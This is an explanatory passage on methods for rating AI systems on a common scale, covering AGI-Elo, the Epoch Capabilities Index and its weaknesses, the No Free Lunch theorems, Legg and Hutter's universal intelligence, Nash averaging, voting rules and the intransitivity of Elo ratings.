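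That link to the rest of the set is the same idea as Spearman's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a version of the two-parameter model to benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and notes that this is equally a model with one common factor. The typical AI model in the data has results on 17 tests. Fitted and actual scores correlate at 0.88 for the median test and 0.70 for the worst. The fitted model ranks AI models in nearly the same order as the firm's own composite index, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. The two-parameter model therefore changes little when AI models have taken much the same tests, and is mainly useful for comparing those that have taken different ones.

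### AGI-Elo: rating single images, questions and traffic scenes

Shuo Sun and colleagues tried this kind of joint rating in *AGI-Elo*, using six established data sets. The vision tasks are naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet) and locating objects in a scene (COCO). The language tasks are answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and solving programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The action tasks are predicting where other road users will go (Waymo) and planning a route for a car (NAVSIM).

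Every system and every test case starts with a new player's Glicko rating of 1500. Each match is between a system and a test case. On ImageNet, MMLU and LiveCodeBench, the system either wins or loses, and on LiveCodeBench it wins only if its program passes all the tests. On the other three benchmarks, the system gets a score between 0 and 1, which works like a partial draw. The roughly 1.8 million matches run in random order, and each one updates both ratings. The divisor is always 400, so all test cases have the same discrimination, and the method is in effect a Rasch model fitted one match at a time.

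| Task (data set) | Test cases | Systems | Best AI rating | Hardest case | Gap | Prediction error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 50,000 | 20 | 2035 | 2390 | 355 | 4.8 |
| Locating objects (COCO) | 4,952 | 20 | 1746 | 2133 | 387 | 1.7 |
| Answering questions (MMLU) | 13,957 | 20 | 2159 | 2446 | 287 | 6.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 880 | 20 | 1940 | 2263 | 324 | 4.5 |
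| Predicting traffic (Waymo) | 44,097 | 7 | 1690 | 2014 | 325 | 3.5 |
| Planning a route (NAVSIM) | 12,147 | 7 | 2041 | 2273 | 233 | 5.5 |

To check the ratings, Sun and colleagues grouped test cases with similar ratings and compared each system's average score in the group with the score the formula predicts. The average error ranged from 1.7 to 6.6 points out of 100. This is decent evidence that the Elo curve has roughly the right shape for these tasks, but weaker evidence that the ratings predict new results, because the final ratings were calculated from the same matches used to check them. Averaging over a group can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when a system does better than predicted on birds and worse on dogs.

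They also report that ranking the systems by rating gives almost the same order as ranking them by average score, with correlations of at least 0.9985. The Rasch model leads us to expect this, because every system attempted every case. The ratings therefore add almost nothing to the order, but they do provide a prediction for each pairing of system and test case, and a measure of how far apart the systems are. On ImageNet, for example, AlexNet (2012) has a rating of 1586 and ConvNeXt-Large (2022) has 2035. On an image where AlexNet has a 50 per cent chance of success, ConvNeXt-Large should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

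The most ambitious result is the "gap to mastery", the number of points by which the best AI systems fall short of mastering a task. Sun and colleagues define mastery as having at least a given chance of solving the task's hardest test case. The gap is 233 to 387 points for a 50 per cent chance and 1,031 to 1,185 points for a 99 per cent chance. The second range adds no new information, because under the Elo formula, moving from 50 to 99 per cent always takes another 798 points.

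The gaps depend heavily on the rating of a single test case, which the method measures poorly. Each photograph plays 20 matches and each traffic clip only seven. Under Glicko's standard formulas, even if all the opponents were evenly matched and precisely rated, 20 matches would leave a rating deviation of about 76 points and seven would leave about 123. The highest of 50,000 such ratings will be too high on average, for the same reason that the best of many noisy Arena scores is. If every system fails a case, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, and its rating stays finite only because it started at 1500. A question with a wrong answer in the key would produce the same results. A gap to the hardest 1 per cent of cases would be more trustworthy than a gap to the single hardest case.

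NAVSIM also includes a human competitor, which is the recorded path of the person who originally drove the car. Its rating is about 212 points above that of the best AI system and within 21 points of the rating needed for an even chance on the hardest scene. The data set treats the recorded path as the correct answer, so the comparison favours the human. It also involves only one kind of driving record, so we can't infer much from it about where people in general would fall.

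Ratings from different data sets are not comparable, because no match connects the six pools. For example, the 2159 on MMLU can't be ranked against the 2035 on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues could have connected the two language tasks, since seven AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted both, but the image classifiers and the driving programs have no system in common. *AGI-Elo* therefore provides six separate scales with the same design. A general scale would need solvers that attempt more than one kind of task.

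### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The ECI uses such solvers. Its formula, which Ho and colleagues introduced, is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in the place of a problem:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. As in the earlier example of mixed problems, a benchmark with both easy and hard questions has a shallow slope, because scores rise gradually as capability increases.

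The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each AI model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90 per cent interval. The calculation uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about an AI model's release date, maker or the computing power behind it.

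Suppose an old AI model has taken only benchmark P, and a new one has taken only benchmark R. To keep the arithmetic simple, say P has a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1.

The old AI model scores 27 per cent on P, a log-odds of −1, which puts the model at 90, 10 points below the benchmark. Two AI models from the years between have taken both tests. They score 73 and 88 per cent on P, which puts them at 110 and 120. On R they score only 12 and 27 per cent, or log-odds of −2 and −1. The log-odds on R therefore rise by 1 over 10 points of capability, so R's slope is also 0.1. The more capable model would need 10 more points to score 50 per cent on R, so R has a difficulty of 130.

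The new AI model scores 73 per cent on R, which gives it a rating of 140. That is 50 points above the old model, although the two have taken no test in common. The formula predicts that the new model would score 98 per cent on P and the old one 2 per cent on R, so neither test could have compared them well.

Finding the slope of R takes two intermediate AI models, and the result depends a lot on their scores. If the weaker one had scored 18 per cent on R instead of 12, R's slope would have appeared about half as steep, and the new AI model would have been rated 158 instead of 140. The real fit has many more links, so a single odd score matters much less, but this kind of error can still be large where there are few links.

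GPT-5 mini is a real example of a model that links two benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists it, at its medium setting, with an ECI of 142. It scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19 per cent on FrontierMath. Both scores are informative, so they help show how far apart the two benchmarks are.

Epoch AI excludes AI models with too few informative results. Its current method requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjusting for things like the success rate of random guessing. Ten scores of 99 per cent from saturated benchmarks may measure an AI model's ability less precisely than one score of 60 per cent.

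The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings, and so is the size of the unit, because doubling every C and D while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These fixed scores have no margin of error, and every other AI model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them. Like an Elo rating, the ECI has no maximum. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, and warns that this can shift an AI model's score slightly even if its own results haven't changed.

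GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this scale, 16 points above GPT-5. That gap implies that its odds of success are about 29 times GPT-5's on ARC-AGI, but only 3.6 times on WeirdML. Two newer AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

There are also versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate the AI models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that domain. Lee's figure of 170 for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics means that GPT-6 Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from an AI model with a general ECI of 170. It doesn't mean that it is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute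 sense. Epoch AI scales the domain versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

The cybersecurity version needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index contains almost none on that subject, so the index is general only across the subjects its 41 benchmarks cover.

### Weak points of the index

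For the ECI, Ho and colleagues had only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. When they required less overlap between benchmarks, most estimates barely changed, but more AI models came out with surprisingly high or low scores. New benchmarks matter most for placing the newest AI models, but few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the scores fall on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

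Other researchers have met the same problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale to track the price of AI services. It uses ten benchmarks that connect older and newer AI models and still separate the recent ones. It also pulls uncertain estimates toward the average of AI models that went on sale in the same month. This should reduce the typical error, but it would make a poorly tested AI model look ordinary for its date even if it wasn't. The ECI doesn't use dates, so it is noisier for poorly tested AI models but safer for studying change over time.

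Two scales with the same name and method are comparable only if enough results link them. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes a private version of the ECI at Anthropic, covering about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores can't be compared with the published ones because too few results connect the internal data to the public data.

Thin links can also give the calculation more than one solution. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside reconstruction, adds nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. In four of its ten runs, the calculation reached a second solution that placed the human levels slightly differently. As a result, the dates at which AI would overtake them shifted by a few months to several years.

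A second weakness is that the ECI treats each benchmark as one item. MMLU has roughly 16,000 questions, but the fit uses only the percentage answered correctly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, even though the AI models' answers would be the same. They used whole benchmarks because many developers don't publish results question by question, and restricting the index to those who do would have greatly narrowed its range. *AGI-Elo* rates every question but, unlike the ECI, doesn't link tasks. Fitting individual questions from many linked benchmarks would combine both strengths if the data existed.

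Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned AI models to particular benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately on nine recent benchmarks for which a leading developer had publicly reported a score and on ten for which none had. Capabilities were 0.12 higher on the first group, in the original units, which is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, so this is not good evidence of tuning. Nor is it good evidence against tuning, because with so few benchmarks only a big effect would have been detectable, and developers who train on benchmark-style questions in general could raise scores on both groups. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune more aggressively. If so, the index makes open-weight models look closer to the leading closed models than they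 are.

Selective publication is a related risk, because developers choose which results to announce. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones.

Finally, Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialist AI model may be very capable in its own field and still have a low ECI. This is partly because it fails at everything else. The slopes can lower its score further, because a benchmark on which specialists excel and generalists do not will fit the common pattern badly and so carry less weight. Ho and colleagues found mild specialisation among the leading AI models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The common pattern still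 mostly holds, as the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

A high score can also mislead. Hong gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. The index compares AI models with each other and with benchmarks, so this result doesn't contradict it. To find out what ECI a job requires, someone would have to treat the job as another problem and test AI models with known scores on it.

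## Which problems should count, and how much?

In the early 2000s, Masum and colleagues first proposed rating general intelligence with a chess-style system, comparing AI systems in pairs across a broad range of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter judged the proposal incomplete because nobody had worked out which tasks to use or how much each should count.

If every possible problem counted equally, no method of solving problems would be better than any other, so all minds would tie in the ranking.

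### If every possible problem counts equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for problems of search. In their setting, a problem is a function f that gives a value to each of a finite number of options. A solver tries the options one at a time, looking for a good value. If d is the sequence of values that solver a finds in its first m tries, then for any two solvers

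Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both solvers.

Suppose each of four closed boxes may or may not hold a prize, which makes 16 possible arrangements. If all 16 are equally likely, an unopened box has a 50 per cent chance of holding a prize, whatever the opened boxes contained. One solver might open the boxes from left to right, while another looks next to any prize it has already found. The second does better when prizes are clustered and worse when they are spread out, but the two do equally well on average over all 16 arrangements.

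Besides equal weights, the theorem assumes that the options and values are finite in number, which is always true on a digital computer. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result mostly fails for functions on the real numbers. The theorem also assumes that solvers learn about a problem only by trying options, whereas someone who reads an exam question or the rules of chess learns a lot before the first attempt. Finally, it counts only distinct tries and ignores computing time.

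The equal weighting is the assumption that matters most. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all solvers tie if and only if any two problems that differ only in which option has which value are equally likely. If one prize is equally likely to be in any of the four boxes, finding it takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order the boxes are opened in. If people tend to hide the prize on the left, starting on the left takes fewer tries on average.

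Real problems usually break this condition because similar options tend to have similar results. A cake baked at 181 degrees tastes much like one baked at 180. Igel and Toussaint prove that if a set of problems has a real limit on how sharply values change between neighbouring options, solvers need not tie on it, because shuffling the values would produce jumps sharper than the limit allows. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that the full set of functions includes many that would never arise in a real problem.

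So some solvers are better than others in the real world, but the theorem doesn't tell us which. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that solvers tie again if we average over all possible ways of weighting problems. How well a solver does depends on how well it matches the weighting it faces. Every rating therefore relies on an assumption about how future problems relate to past ones. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search methods. Even if Smith's methods have beaten Jones's on most past problems, we have no reason to expect this to continue without such an assumption.

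The theorem also came up in a public argument between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but accepted that the theorem limits any finite system. The distinction is useful because a solver can be good at most of the problems that people, animals and machines meet, even though no solver can beat random guessing over all possible search problems.

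### Weighting problems by simplicity

Legg and Hutter proposed a weighting meant to suit any kind of mind. They start from the informal definition that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The total reward is never more than 1. Games, puzzles and exams can all take this form.

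They include every environment that a computer program can simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Instead, simpler environments get more weight, and the measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

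Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum covers all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 30 bits.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simple pattern.

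A problem's complexity does not determine its difficulty. An intricate environment that always gives the full reward is complex, but no agent can fail in it. A short program can specify a very hard problem, such as factoring large numbers.

The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic learning program, which only records which action brought the most reward after each observation, scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights them by the same simplicity rule, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might not score far below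 humans.

Unlike an Elo rating, an agent's universal intelligence does not depend on its competitors. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition that practical tests could only approximate.

Simplicity is also a disputed basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Wolpert makes the related point that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems will arise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends the assumption by observing that sequences too irregular to compress are extremely uncommon in practice, even though they make up nearly all possible long sequences. This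 is a good reason to give simple problems more weight than a uniform average would, but it doesn't justify halving the weight with every extra bit of program length.

Because of the halving, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Running a shop or treating a patient would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe, so skill at either would hardly affect the score.

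### The ranking depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Switching to another machine lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. A 10-bit translator makes almost no difference for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the score comes mostly from environments with very short programs.

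Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the ranking can depend on the choice of reference machine. Some reference machine gives 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment in which the first action decides whether an agent gets the full reward forever or nothing. On that machine, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. Changing which action is right can move AIXI from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it as close to the top as one likes.

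Hutter co-authored both the measure and this criticism of it. The original paper had already acknowledged that the ranking could change with the machine, and suggested allowing only simple reference machines, in the expectation that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried this with one simple machine. They got a sensible ranking of several learning programs, and the ranking held when they made minor changes to the machine.

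Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt was to derive a stable set of weights for machines from how easily they simulate each other, but no such weights exist. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Short translators might not prevent rigging either. Leike and Hutter's construction needs a translator of only 10 bits in one direction to put a chosen agent within 0.001 of the top. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the agent's program, which is very short for an agent that does nothing.

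The formula therefore doesn't provide a single objective ranking of minds. So far, the evidence on whether the rankings from ordinary machines differ much comes from simple agents.

### How copies of a task can change the winner

A practical test uses a limited set of tasks and usually gives them equal weight. Suppose mind A scores 90 and 40 on two tasks, while mind B scores 60 on both. A leads by an average of 65 to 60. Adding a copy of the second task lowers A's average to about 57 and leaves B's at 60, so B now leads, although neither mind has changed.

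This can happen without anyone cheating. Mathematics problems are easy to write and mark, so a collection of tests can easily contain five that measure much the same skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness.

David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a remedy called Nash averaging in 2018. It uses an imaginary game in which one player picks a competitor and the other picks a task. The first player receives the competitor's score on that task, and the second loses the same amount. The method then finds the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. A competitor's rating is its average score on the mix of tasks that the second player uses at equilibrium.

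To see how this works, add a third competitor, C, who scores 40 on the first task and 90 on the second. If the task player chose the first task more than half the time, A would average more than 65. If it chose the second more than half the time, C would. The best it can do is to choose each task half the time, which gives A and C ratings of 65 and B a rating of 60. When someone adds a copy of the second task, the task player divides that task's half between the two versions, and all the ratings stay the same. Plain averages would change to 57 for A, 60 for B and 73 for C, taking A from joint first to last. (With only A and B, several mixes suit the task player equally well, so the method also needs a rule for choosing between them.)

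The drawback is that the task player looks for tasks with low scores. Suppose a faulty task enters the set, on which A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 0. The task player will choose it every time, and B will win with a rating of 2. The comparison of ranking methods by Lanctot and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that Nash averaging tended to concentrate on unrepresentative tasks. This is a serious risk for a general scale, because many of the hardest items in a benchmark may have wrong answer keys.

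Other methods treat each task as a voter that ranks the competitors. Under Copeland's rule, the competitor that wins the most head-to-head majority votes comes first. Ranked Pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Because ballots record only order, a task marked out of 1,000 has no more influence than one marked out of 10, but a lead of one point also counts as much as a lead of 50.

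Voting does not solve the problem of copied tasks, though. In the original example, A and B have one vote each, and the copy gives B a two-to-one majority. A more direct fix is to group similar tasks and give each group one vote, but somebody must then judge how similar two tasks have to be to share a group.

### Which methods need the fewest trials?

Testing every competitor on every task is expensive. Lanctot and colleagues mention that a full evaluation on one public set of language tasks can cost thousands of dollars. They studied a cheaper procedure called active evaluation. In each round, the ranking method picks one task and two competitors to test, then uses their scores to update its ranking. They averaged the error over 10,000 rounds, so methods that find a good ranking early do better.

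The table shows how well several methods identified and ordered the best three of eight competitors. The error is a weighted average of the share of the true top three that a method left out, with weight 5/7, and the share of pairs within that top three that it put in the wrong order, with weight 2/7. The artificial data had 50 tasks, each with its own ranking of the competitors. These rankings were mostly close to the true overall ranking in one version of the data and varied more in the other.

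| Method | Artificial tasks, similar rankings (error, %) | Artificial tasks, varied rankings (error, %) | 57 Atari games (error, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.3 | 4.9 | 24.2 |
| Elo | 0.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 1.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Ranked Pairs | 2.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Proportional representation | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Nash averaging | 12.4 | 28.5 | 24.1 |

No method was best on all three sets. As with the full rankings described earlier, plain averaging did well on artificial data and badly on Atari, while Elo was never far behind the best. Nash averaging did badly throughout. (Its Atari figure is for a version that updates after every round, while the other two are for one that refits all the data.)

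The proportional-representation method was the best at choosing which tasks to test. It draws mostly on a small group of tasks whose rankings represent those of the full set. It did best when the tasks varied more. Most of the other methods chose tasks at random, so the differences between those methods come mainly from how they combined results.

These errors measure how quickly a method finds a target ranking, and the target for Atari gave all 57 games equal weight. Anyone who thinks some games deserve more weight would have a different target, and might find that a different method works best.

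### Simplicity, economic value or difficulty for humans

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, write a system's general performance as its expected score on a task drawn at random from a distribution Q:

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the score of system M on task t. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same form, with Q determined by simplicity. Two other obvious choices are to weight tasks by their economic value or by how difficult humans find them.

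Weighting problems by simplicity would give first place to the mind that learns basic patterns in the fewest attempts. This is the least human-centred of the three weightings, and the only one that does not obviously put a crow at a disadvantage. But it gives almost no credit for the detailed knowledge of the world that most jobs require.

Weighting problems by economic value would rank highest whoever does the best-paid work, which would suit someone forecasting the effect of AI on jobs. Dhar and colleagues also favour practical tasks, because they found that models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not match those in LMArena's votes or on several everyday language tasks. But prices change. People once earned a living doing arithmetic, which machines now do for almost nothing. If the weights followed prices, a machine that made a service cheap would lower the weight of its own best skill.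 Fixing the weights in a base year, as some price indexes do, would avoid this but leave out new kinds of work.

Weighting problems by how hard humans find them would favour minds that can solve what most people cannot. FrontierMath, with its research-level problems, follows this approach. But difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for other minds. A pocket calculator would get a lot of credit for multiplying ten-digit numbers, while recognising a friend's face, which most people do without effort, would count for very little.

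The choice of weights can decide who ranks first, as an invented example shows. A simple learning program scores 95 on predicting repeating patterns, 5 on handling customer complaints and 0 on proving new theorems. An office worker scores 80, 85 and 5 on the same tasks, and an AI system built for mathematics scores 60, 30 and 70. If three approaches each give 90 per cent of the weight to a different task and 5 per cent to each of the others, the program, the worker and the AI system each rank first under one of them.

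| Competitor | Weighted by simplicity | Weighted by economic value | Weighted by difficulty for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Office worker | 77 | 81 | 13 |
| Mathematics system | 59 | 34 | 68 |

Each approach ranks a different competitor first. Reporting scores separately by difficulty would show where each competitor is strong. Dhar and colleagues note that two systems with the same average can behave very differently, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. But their formula can't serve as a rating by itself. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond would score as more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 20, because its successes cover a narrower range.

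Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one mind does better than another on every task in a limited set, it ranks higher under any weighting of those tasks. This can't happen over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first one's choice forever and gives the other nothing. For a limited set of tasks, an evaluator can check how much the weights matter by recalculating the ranking under several weightings and counting how many pairs change places.

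## When do contest results fit on a single line?

If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, Elo ratings imply that A beats C 90 per cent of the time. A 75 per cent win rate is odds of 3 to 1, and on an Elo scale the two odds multiply to give 9 to 1. Results fit the scale exactly only if odds multiply this way along every chain of competitors.

In log-odds, the rule becomes a sum. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds that A beats B. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that ratings can reproduce a complete table of win rates if and only if

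ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0

for every three competitors. In the example, 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0. If some pairs have never met, the sum must be zero around every closed loop of pairs that have, as Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. This also covers minds rated against problems. There the shortest loop runs from one mind to a problem, to a second mind, to a second problem and back.

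The condition is demanding. Ten competitors form 45 pairs, but ten ratings have only nine independent gaps between them. Once the ratings are set to match nine suitably chosen win rates, they must also match the other 36 without further adjustment.

### How a failure of the rule can change the ranking

Suppose A beats C only 80 per cent of the time instead of 90. The order A, B, C still agrees with every head-to-head result, but no Elo ratings predict 75 per cent for A against B, 75 for B against C and 80 for A against C. If all pairs play equally often, the best fit predicts 70, 70 and 85. A link function that flattens out sooner would fit all three results.

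Other results fit no curve. Suppose A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time. A usually beats B, so A must have the higher rating. A is then further above C than B is, so A should beat C more than 88 per cent of the time, but it does so only 60 per cent of the time.

Elo gets the order wrong in this case. When all pairs play equally often, it ranks competitors by total wins. Over 100 games per pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, so Elo puts B about 20 points above A, even though A beats everyone. The example is Xing's, with the percentages rounded. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows the same reversal in a range of cases where one player narrowly beats everyone and the runner-up beats the third by a wide margin.

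Xing suggests how human judges could produce such results. A vote close to 50–50 may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. If B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages are subtle, the votes will understate how good A is, and collecting more votes of the same kind will not correct this.

### A cycle from three ordinary rankings

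Suppose three minds, A, B and C, attempt three tasks. They rank A, B, C on task 1; B, C, A on task 2; and C, A, B on task 3. Each contest uses one of these tasks, chosen at random.

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each mind therefore beats the next at odds of 2 to 1. By the product rule, A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time, but A wins only 33 per cent of the time. The results violate transitivity, which requires that A tends to beat C if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C.

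Each mind wins half its contests, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 per cent for every pairing. The equal ratings are a fair summary, because each mind comes first, second and third once, but the prediction is wrong for every pair, and more contests don't correct it.

The table compares this cycle with the earlier examples. Elo's predictions are in the same order as the actual results.

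| A beats B (%) | B beats C (%) | A beats C (%) | Elo's predictions (%) | Elo's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 90 | 75, 75, 90 | A, B, C |
| 75 | 75 | 80 | 70, 70, 85 | A, B, C |
| 60 | 88 | 60 | 47, 75, 73 | B, A, C |
| 67 | 67 | 33 | 50, 50, 50 | All equal |

Cycles also make ratings depend on who else enters. If someone adds an exact copy of B to the cycle, A gains another opponent it usually beats, and C gains another it usually loses to. Elo then rates A about 29 points above both copies of B and 58 above C, although none of the minds has changed.

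### Tasks as voters: Condorcet and Arrow

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates the way the tasks above rank the minds, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. His theorem applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. If the rule ranks X above Y whenever every voter does, and its order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two, then it must always follow one particular voter, a dictator, whatever the others prefer.

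Some of these assumptions are more convincing than others when tasks take the place of voters. Unanimity is convincing because a mind that does better on every task should rank higher. The ban on a dictator also makes sense for a measure of general ability, although an evaluator doesn't owe tasks equal treatment and may have good reason to give one of them most of the weight.

The condition that only X's and Y's own results matter is harder to defend. Elo violates it by design, because results against C are evidence about A and B. This means a new entrant can change the order of two minds already ranked, as the copy of B did.

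Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. If most tasks rank minds in similar orders, the sets that cause problems may rarely occur, but this would have to be tested empirically.

Finally, Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, whereas most tests produce scores. Averaging scores meets Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, and averages can't form a cycle. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on another, so it avoids Arrow's result only if someone has already decided how much each task counts.

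A Condorcet winner is a competitor that beats every other competitor head to head. Lanctot and colleagues note that Soft Condorcet Optimization, one of the ranking methods they tested, puts a Condorcet winner first at its optimum whenever one exists. In the example where A beats both rivals 60 per cent of the time, it would rank A first, while Elo ranks B first. A is the better choice for someone who wants the likely winner of a direct match, and B for someone who wants the most wins against this pool.

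### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

Most real tables of results are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two parts using a method from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics. They convert each win rate to log-odds, then average each competitor's log-odds against the whole pool, including itself at zero. These averages are the ratings. The differences between ratings form the transitive part of the table, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

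In the example where A beats B 75 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent and A beats C 80 per cent, the log-odds are 1.10, 1.10 and 1.39. A's rating is its average log-odds, (0 + 1.10 + 1.39)/3, or 0.83. B's is 0 and C's is −0.83. The differences between these ratings predict log-odds of 0.83, 0.83 and 1.66. The remainder is 0.27 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a small rock-paper-scissors cycle on top of a clear ranking. This cycle accounts for about 5 per cent of the table's total squared log-odds. In the three-task cycle, every average is zero and the cyclic part is 100 per cent.

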